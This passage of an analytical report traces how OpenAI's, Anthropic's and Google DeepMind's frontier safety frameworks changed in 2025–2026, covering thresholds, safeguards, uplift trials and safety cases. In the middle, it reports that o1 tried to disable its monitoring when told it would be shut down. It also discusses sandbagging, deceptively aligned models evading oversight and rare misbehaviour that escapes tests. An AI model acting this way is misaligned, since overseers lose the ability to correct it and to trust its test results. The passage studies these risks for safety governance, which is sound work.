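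OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It planned to address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported the objection that the change made a mandatory test for political disinformation voluntary. OpenAI has a reasonable case under its last criterion, because political manipulation usually works slowly. But in the beta it had described persuasion at the "critical" level as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, and version 2 gives no new evidence that this was wrong. The old persuasion category also included tests for deception.

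OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before it tracks it, so a dangerous ability can go untracked because nobody yet knows how to test for it well. Version 2 puts some of these abilities into five "research categories", which OpenAI promises to study. "Long-range autonomy" is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. "Sandbagging" means deliberately doing worse on a safety test than in real use. The others are autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI said it could not fully study nuclear and radiological weapons without access to classified information.

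OpenAI's o1 had already tried to undermine safeguards in testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, strongly instructed o1 to pursue a goal and led it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on that goal. In 5 percent of these tests, o1 tried to disable the monitoring.

OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work. But in the beta version, safeguards had to bring a model's risk down to medium or below, and a medium rating also served as a public warning. In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave its first medium rating, to deep research, almost a year before it treated any model as High. OpenAI also narrowed the High level for biology. Under the beta, a model reached High if it could help an expert develop a new threat, even a weak one, because this could be an early sign of more dangerous capabilities.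 In version 2, High covers only help for novices with known threats.

The largest additions concern safeguards. OpenAI stopped repeating ability tests on the model with safeguards in place, which it now called a "flawed approach". Staff instead write a Safeguards Report, which resembles a short safety case. It lists the ways a severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. To show that malicious users cannot cause the harm, OpenAI can argue that they cannot get the model to help, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

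Version 2 deals separately with misaligned models, meaning those that might cause harm by themselves. OpenAI can argue that a model lacks the autonomy to cause harm, that its values or its obedience to instructions would prevent it, that people and other AI systems would stop it, or that it has no technical means to act. A single argument may be enough for a given path to harm.

### The clause on rivals' safeguards

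Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

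OpenAI argues that such a release would raise global risk and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If terrorists can get the same weapons advice from an unprotected model, blocking it in ChatGPT prevents less harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the clause as a response to shifts in the "frontier landscape".

Fortune reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. AI Lab Watch, which assesses AI companies' safety practices, was more favourable in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It preferred a public announcement to reducing safeguards quietly, and thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But it did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival.

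Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, the clause ties its minimum standard to the least careful serious competitor. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because if five companies each decide that reducing their own safeguards adds little risk, the combined increase may still be large. Competitors' behaviour matters even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, because version 2 lists the risk from other companies' models among the factors the Safety Advisory Group weighs when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

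### Safeguards with no stated level of assurance

AI Lab Watch thought version 2 had a more sensible structure than the beta and better explained how tests and safeguards fit together. It welcomed the end of post-mitigation scoring and the attention to misaligned models inside the company. Its main complaint was that version 2 doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right standard for any dangerous ability, so reviewers have nothing to measure against. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case had a numerical limit on the yearly probability of disaster. The beta's limit of medium was badly measured, but it was a fixed point on a scale. The threshold for biology is also vague. AI Lab Watch observed that it could refer to a model that enables 0.01 percent of novices to make a weapon or one that enables all of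 them.

OpenAI has some excuse, since many of the techniques still need research and it presents its list of safeguards as illustrative. Open wording can work if strict reviewers examine each case. At OpenAI, however, the leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can overrule the group.

The section on misaligned models has a more basic problem. OpenAI's suggested evidence includes testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour and the record of earlier models in use. AI Lab Watch replied that a model working against its developers might misbehave so rarely that tests would miss it. If a model took a harmful action once in every million, a test of 10,000 actions would have about a 1 percent chance of catching one, but 100 million actions in use would produce about 100. The record of earlier models is even weaker evidence, because a more capable model may behave differently.

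AI Lab Watch also criticised how version 2 treats test results. The framework still calls them a lower bound on what a model can do, but OpenAI needs an upper bound to show that a model is below a threshold. It could get one by adding a safety buffer for better prompts and tools, as Anthropic had tried to do with its sixfold margin, but version 2 does not mention a buffer. Version 2 therefore only partly solves the problem that reasoning models had exposed. OpenAI promises to use the best available scaffolding and the most powerful settings, and to reassess its tests as techniques improve, but it does not specify how far below the threshold a score must be.

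AI Lab Watch called the new wording on outside checks "weaker but more honest" because, in its view, OpenAI had ignored the promise of independent audits in the beta version.

### Whether the scope and premise changed

Applying the five questions shows that reasoning models and agents had made the beta framework's tests inadequate, and that the growing need for safeguards had revealed weaknesses in how the framework judged them. OpenAI could have fixed both problems with patches, but it made more extensive changes.

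The beta defined deployment as release for use outside the company. Version 2 also covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use, which accounts for the harm a model can do before any customer has it. OpenAI narrowed the scope elsewhere by removing persuasion and dropping the automatic tests tied to growth in computing power.

OpenAI also changed the framework's premise. It had been releasing models because they were too weak to cause severe harm, and now expected to release models that could cause such harm if they lacked safeguards. OpenAI kept the if-then logic, since the beta had already allowed for dangerous models with strong protections. But it replaced the method for deciding whether those protections were adequate, so version 2 counts as a rebuild.

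Reasoning models explain only part of the rewrite. OpenAI linked its faster testing directly to them, and its new emphasis on safeguards followed the warning in the deep research card. But the clause on rivals and the removal of persuasion do not address any new ability. Commercial pressure may also have influenced the faster testing, since The Decoder noted that version 2 came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

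At least for biology, OpenAI rewrote the framework before it needed the new safeguard rules. It first treated a system, ChatGPT agent, as High capability in biology in July 2025, three months after writing those rules.

### Where autonomy ended up

Version 2 split the old autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement remained a tracked risk, but a High rating there requires only stronger security. Under the beta framework, a high autonomy score would have blocked release until safeguards lowered it. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories because OpenAI thought its accounts of how they could cause harm were not yet developed enough for tracking.

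The change removed a binding limit. Under the beta, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild would have been rated Critical, and OpenAI could not have continued developing it without safeguards that lowered the rating. Version 2 lists only a "potential response" to the same ability, which is to make it a tracked category. For long-range autonomy, the potential response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model also reaches High or Critical in a tracked risk.

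On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. For that level, version 2 of the framework lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement before large-scale use inside the company. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

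Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the wording. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that its tests and its Safety Advisory Group's judgement supported its view of the model.

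The text partly supports each side. The list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project. But the description of the danger next to it mentions long-range autonomy, and AI Lab Watch had noted in its review of version 2 that the requirement might depend on such autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has a practical weakness, however. In the same system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a general test of command-line work. If a safeguard is required only when a model has an ability that nobody can measure, the company can always argue that the safeguard is not yet required. OpenAI already monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

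Almost ten months after the rewrite, OpenAI had still not turned its research on autonomy into a rule it could apply. It promised to clarify the wording in a future version. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported new doubts about whether OpenAI had complied with the same requirement. By 18 August, according to Constantin, the company was rewriting the framework again. Version 2 had been in force for sixteen months by then, about as long as the beta.

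## Biological knowledge and thresholds that tests could not settle

Anthropic also found in 2025 that it could no longer rely on its models being too weak to cause serious harm, but its framework already had rules for that situation. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which its Responsible Scaling Policy required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule it out.

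### The rule for uncertain results

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force at the time, defined the threshold by a comparison. Staff had to estimate how far someone with a basic science background, funding and up to a year could get towards such a weapon with full access to the model, and how far the same person could get with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic admitted that the comparison was hard to make in practice.

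The policy put the burden of proof on the company. To keep a model under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, staff had to do four things:

- identify the most likely and most serious ways in which people could misuse the model;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- test a version without safety training, allowing for the tools and techniques a realistic attacker would have;
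- forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would install the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model did not need ASL-4. According to a footnote, this might go on for a long time, with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold but whose risk the company could not rule out.

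The rule treats the two possible mistakes differently because a missing filter could contribute to a catastrophe, while an unnecessary one uses computing power and annoys some biologists. The rule also lets a company act before it has determined what its model can do, if the next set of safeguards is ready.

Anthropic published a non-binding outline of its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if nobody had shown they were necessary. It wanted to have them working early and start learning from their faults.

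### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

Anthropic presented its evidence in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It focused on biology, ran no chemical weapons tests of its own, and left nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency. The main results for Opus 4 were mixed.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People planning to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8× uplift acceptable, 5× a significant added risk | 2.53× |
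| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% safe, above 80% dangerous | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, as Sonnet 3.7 had been |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

"Uplift" is how much the model improves people's results. Anthropic says it runs trials with people because a quiz cannot test whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice. In this trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent and the group with Opus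 4 averaged 63 percent, which gives the uplift of 2.53×. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake.

This result was below the maximum that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger. That was sensible with such small groups. The Opus group would have reached 2.8× with a score of 70 percent, seven points higher than its actual score, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way.

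The trial also could not have given a clear warning on Anthropic's main measure, which required an uplift of 5×. The control group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have given an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic's alternative measure, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points.

The first virology task was the only test on which Opus 4 passed a threshold that the models kept under ASL-2 had not reached. Opus 4 scored 83 percent and Sonnet 4 scored 55 percent. On the second task, they scored 72 and 64 percent, both in the range that called for more investigation. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average on the virology questions with images, and had done slightly better than Opus 4 on the weapons questions. The decision on Opus 4 rested on the overall pattern of results and on specialists' opinions. After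 extended conversations with the model, Deloitte's biosecurity staff reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, though they also saw errors that would have stopped many people.

This evidence was weak, but it was more than other companies had published. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

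### What the safeguards consist of

The ASL-3 safeguards protect against two routes to a dangerous model: tricking the public version into helping, and stealing the weights.

To deal with trickery, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read each request and answer as it appears and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting that reliably get past all the safeguards. Anthropic was less concerned about isolated facts, because experts had told it that a weapon-maker would need help through many exchanges over a long period.

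Anthropic expected people to find some jailbreaks despite its classifiers. It therefore uses slower monitoring systems to look for jailbreaks the classifiers missed, rewards outside researchers who report them, and retrains the classifiers on similar examples within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with legitimate needs can get exemptions.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that the company used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One requires two people to approve access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because a model's weights are so large, this limit would make them slower to steal and give staff more time to notice.

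These safeguards were a patch. Anthropic used them to replace protections that were no longer adequate for its most capable model, following a rule it had written in advance. It said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

### OpenAI's parallel decision

OpenAI reached the same point within two months. In June 2025 it warned that it expected its next models to reach the High level in biology. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI said it did this as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its safeguards resembled Anthropic's. It trained the model to refuse certain requests, monitored conversations automatically and acted against offending accounts.

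Two companies with differently worded thresholds had therefore both acted without proof that a model had crossed them.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic later called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, three weeks after the release of Opus 4.

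Better evidence would have to come from trials of people doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the leading AI companies belong. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers.

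Participants worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no instructions. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher proportion reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

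Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made people less likely to succeed. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The trial gives some reason to doubt that mid-2025 models transformed what a novice could do, but it cannot rule out a dangerous effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and many participants made limited use of the models. Hong and colleagues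 warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Novices gained far more from AI on written problems than in laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The headline figure of 4.16 times "more accurate" is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the percentages is closer to 3.5.

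One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text cannot teach. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If practical skill is the barrier, better answers from a chatbot might not make novices much more dangerous.

But bad advice from the models was part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND, a research institute, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The analysis found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models were more accurate. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), published a few days earlier, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs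 only basic laboratory skills. If that is right, a trial of current models could find a larger effect than the 2025 trial did.

Such a trial would have the same timing problem. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. At tenfold annual growth, waiting nine months would use up nearly all of a sixfold safety margin. Laboratory trials can still show whether the quick tests predict real ability, but they take too long to help a company decide whether to release its newest model.

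### Which insiders the security standard has to stop

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to apply. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

The new definition of "sophisticated" covers any employee, regardless of skill, who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still requires protection against employees without such access.

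Anthropic argued that the change was appropriate because its threat model involved large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft of the weights. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights, so they contributed little to the overall risk.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard at the last minute. He pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get access to "systems that process model weights", and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that the company could stop organised criminals without meeting the old standard, since hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account.

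Greenblatt's last point is the strongest, because version 2.2 still requires protection against organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies. In its argument about numbers, Anthropic also overlooks that one thief could publish the weights, which would let anyone run the model without its classifiers.

Anthropic may have been right that jailbreaks were the greater danger. But no new ability of Opus 4 explains the amendment, and Anthropic's account does not make clear whether its security would have met the earlier wording. A company that relaxes a requirement just before it takes effect needs to say whether it would have met the original, because if-then commitments are meant to set safeguards before the pressure to release a model begins.

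### Whether Anthropic should already have defined ASL-4

Anthropic promised in its first policy to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It withdrew the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so it would be more practical to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

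*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for abandoning its original commitment. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken it, since the company had never determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold. That defence is weak because the policy required Anthropic to act as though the model had crossed it. A better defence is that the commitment was no longer in force when the model was released in May, but the same criticism then applies to the March amendment.

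Anthropic had done half of what it promised by describing the next weapons threshold in version 2.1. A model would reach this threshold if it could bring a team with the skills of new biology PhDs close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme. Anthropic could therefore test Opus 4 against the threshold, and it concluded that the model was still far from reaching it, partly because the model could not reliably complete complex tasks in computational biology.

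Anthropic expected the higher threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, but had yet to describe what these would involve. The gap had no immediate effect for Opus 4. It would matter if staff became as unsure whether a later model had crossed the higher threshold as they had been about the lower one, because the company would then have to act as though the model had crossed it, without finished safeguards to install. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, before that happened, and cited the zone of ambiguity among its reasons.

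### The new threshold for novel weapons

The replacement policy kept a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. On 26 May 2026, version 3.3 changed the wording of the higher threshold in several ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 printed the old and new wordings side by side.

| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
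|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help | Take the place of scarce human experts |
| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the team achieves | Creates or obtains a weapon and deploys it | Completes the whole process, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
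| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and said its earlier arguments that models were below the threshold would still hold. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* called the change a weakening of the policy, arguing that the new threshold is "strictly harder" to reach because it counts only one kind of help and is based on the assumption that a shortage of leading specialists is the only obstacle that matters.

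The criticism is mostly right. Suppose a model cannot replace a leading specialist but helps many competent teams avoid common mistakes, so that they succeed twice as often. That could count as significant help under the old wording but would not count under the new one. "Strictly harder" goes too far, however, because the new wording lowers the scale of harm from far beyond that of COVID-19 to about the same as COVID-19. A model that could replace the experts needed to make a weapon that harmful would cross the new threshold but perhaps not the old one.

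Another LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, questioned Anthropic's decision not to design new tests for the rewritten threshold. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed. The post objected that Opus 4.8 had done better than Mythos Preview on two of the chemical and biological tests, and that Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview against a different threshold.

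Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a model that crosses the higher threshold to have protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses. For Anthropic's own models, moving the threshold therefore mainly affects which conversations the classifiers must cover.

### Whether such a threshold still works as a trigger

The lower threshold worked as an early warning in May 2025, although nobody could determine whether Opus 4 had crossed it. Anthropic could leave that scientific question open because its policy specified what to do about an uncertain result, the safeguards were nearly ready, and the company could afford them.

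A simpler trigger could have required ASL-3 for any model that beat the experts' average on the virology questions. That rule would have been easy to check and would have applied to Sonnet 3.7. It might have been too cautious, but it would have left less room for judgement when a release was approaching.

But a threshold like this can trigger new safeguards only once. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and in July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having the lower-tier ability. It has also said it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. This is reasonable, but the safety argument now depends on whether the classifiers keep up with better jailbreaks and stronger models, and the threshold does not show when they fall behind.

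The uncertainty is harder to manage at the higher threshold. Anthropic found in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach it. To make such a finding, staff have to judge whether a model can replace one of a few hundred people throughout a process that nobody can safely test in full.

OpenAI is trying tests of research ability that may help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. In another, the model does simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. These tests are harder to pass by recalling published work, but they are still substitutes for the real task. If models pass them all, the companies will again be unable to argue that the risk is low, and this time they will need safeguards that can stop well-funded teams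 with trained scientists.

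## Safety cases built on what a model cannot do or cannot hide

Early safety frameworks relied mainly on the inability argument, which holds that a model is not capable of causing serious harm. By mid-2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology tests could no longer firmly support it. Reasoning models let developers also argue that a model would have to plan any complicated harm in its chain of thought, where people or other models could read the plan. Stronger models have since weakened both arguments.

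### How an inability argument works

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a template for arguing that a model is unable to hack, which a developer could fill in before releasing the model. Several of them worked at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. They chose an inability argument because it is the simplest argument for safety, and because developers already relied on it, often without writing it down.

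The template starts with the top claim that releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues deliberately didn't quantify the risk, because they thought that nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk level and that a figure would suggest more rigour than the evidence had.

The developer then separates known kinds of attack from novel ones. Nobody can list novel attacks beforehand, so the developer promises to watch for them after release, follow a written procedure for revising the safety case, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues attach two objections, or "defeaters", to this promise: the harm could happen faster than anyone could react, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues add that this part of the template offers evidence but no argument that it is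 enough.

For known attacks, the developer writes a set of risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks. The danger is that the AI model would make this person as effective at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The developer must cover at least the easiest harmful attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

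Testers cannot attack a real power grid, so they need proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, like those OpenAI gave to deep research. To interpret a score, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges. The claim fails if a non-expert with the model reaches the apprentices' level. The choice of tasks is a weak point, since a company that wants to release its model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on.

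The developer also has to show that its elicitation was good enough. For the most demanding risk models, testers continue until they see no accidental failures and further effort improves results little. A model might also do badly on purpose, though Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024. They suggested checking for it by fine-tuning the model on correct solutions, but this can fail if the solutions suit the model poorly.

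Attackers may still have something the testers lack, such as a state's private collection of software flaws to train on, so the developer leaves a margin by setting its limit below the dangerous score. A developer that publishes a model's weights needs more foresight because it cannot recall them.

### What happens as the model improves

Suppose a company tests its models with 100 short hacking challenges. Non-experts with a search engine solve 10 of them, and apprentices solve 40. Staff estimate that better tools could add up to 15 points before the next review, so they set the limit at 25. Later they replace the challenges with 100 longer ones and set a new limit. All the numbers are invented.

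| Model and test | Non-experts alone | Apprentices | Limit | Non-experts with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, short challenges | 10 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Model B, short challenges | 10 | 40 | 25 | 34 |
| Model B, long challenges | 4 | 36 | 20 | 9 |
| Model C, long challenges | 4 | 36 | 20 | 52 |

Model A passes easily, because another 15 points would raise the result only to 30. Non-experts using Model B still do worse than apprentices, but better tools could raise their score to 49, which leaves no safety margin.

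The company then finds that each of its challenges needs a single trick, whereas an attack on a real network needs many steps in the right order. Staff write longer challenges, test people on them again and estimate that better tools could now add 16 points. Model B passes the new test. This is a patch because the company has improved a test but kept its top claim and risk model. It would be a bad patch if staff had chosen the new challenges because Model B could not solve them.

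The argument itself fails for Model C, because non-experts who use the model do better than apprentices. The company could write still harder challenges, and Model C might fail them all, but those failures would only show that the model cannot do something even more dangerous.

The company now needs a different top claim. Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives to inability. A control argument is that the model cannot cause the harm because of the safeguards around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but consistently behaves well. Either one requires rebuilding the safety case. The company may be able to keep its framework if it already has rules for such a model, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4.

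A new claim also needs different evidence. The number of times an attacker asks for help doesn't matter if the model lacks the ability, but it matters a great deal if safety relies on safeguards. Suppose the safeguards stop 99.9 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 63 percent, of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Safety now depends on how quickly staff notice repeated attempts and whether the attacker can open new accounts, which hacking tests don't measure.

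### How Google DeepMind's framework took in misalignment

An inability argument about misuse concerns what people could do with a model. Google DeepMind gradually extended its framework to what a model might do by itself.

| Version | Main addition | Change in scope | Change in premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | The original thresholds | Concentrates on misuse | A model below every threshold is safe enough |
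| 2.0 (February 2025) | Deceptive alignment and levels of instrumental reasoning | The model itself can be the source of harm | The company must also ask whether the model could get round its overseers |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Harmful manipulation and wider provisions on misalignment | More kinds of harm | None that binds the company |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked capability levels | Significant harm as well as severe harm | Safeguards or good tendencies can justify using a model that might otherwise undermine human control |

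Deceptive alignment means that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. When Google DeepMind added it to version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described such models as a theoretical problem. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policies, summarises the new provisions as strategies for detecting and monitoring deception. The company based its deceptive alignment levels on instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal, and those steps might include avoiding oversight.

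This was a rebuild because it changed what the framework covered and what the company had to prove. A customer who wants help with a weapon does not control the company's tests, but a deceptive model takes part in them and could behave well only while being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the model may be deceptive.

Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause large-scale harm. OpenAI, by contrast, had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. The new threshold covered another kind of misuse and left the framework's reasoning intact, so it was close to a patch.

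The misalignment provisions in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* did not yet bind the company. The framework described its misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and gave no criteria for when the risk from a model that reached one would be acceptable.

That changed with version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks of significant but not severe harm. One of these levels covers "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it can learn enough about its surroundings, and get around basic oversight well enough, that without extra safeguards the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

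Google DeepMind must then assess the remaining risk periodically. It must judge that risk acceptable before it releases such a model or uses it internally for risky work such as automating AI research. Under this rule, which the company wrote fourteen months after first naming the problem, it has two ways to argue that misalignment risk is acceptable once it can no longer rely on the model's inability. It can argue that its safeguards reduce the risk enough (control), or that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies (trustworthiness).

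The new rule requires a full safety case only at the higher "critical" levels, and it lets Google DeepMind continue developing a model without first judging the risk of misalignment acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security standard for misuse, but called the new governance section thin. It also criticised the company for relying on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

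For misuse, version 3.1 still argues first from what a model cannot do. A model below every critical level is acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels provide a safety margin. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or move these thresholds. It may also move an alert threshold that a model has reached, if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. The framework thus allows the patch that Model B needed, though the company itself decides whether the model is still far enough from the critical level.

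The rules for updated models are better. Google DeepMind compares each update with the last version that had a full assessment of its dangerous abilities, so small improvements add up, as with the weight increases in aviation.

### Reasoning that others can read

Reasoning models seemed to offer a way to trust a model after it had gained dangerous abilities, because hard tasks require the model to write out intermediate steps that a monitor can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from competing AI companies, academia and government, called this a "new and fragile opportunity".

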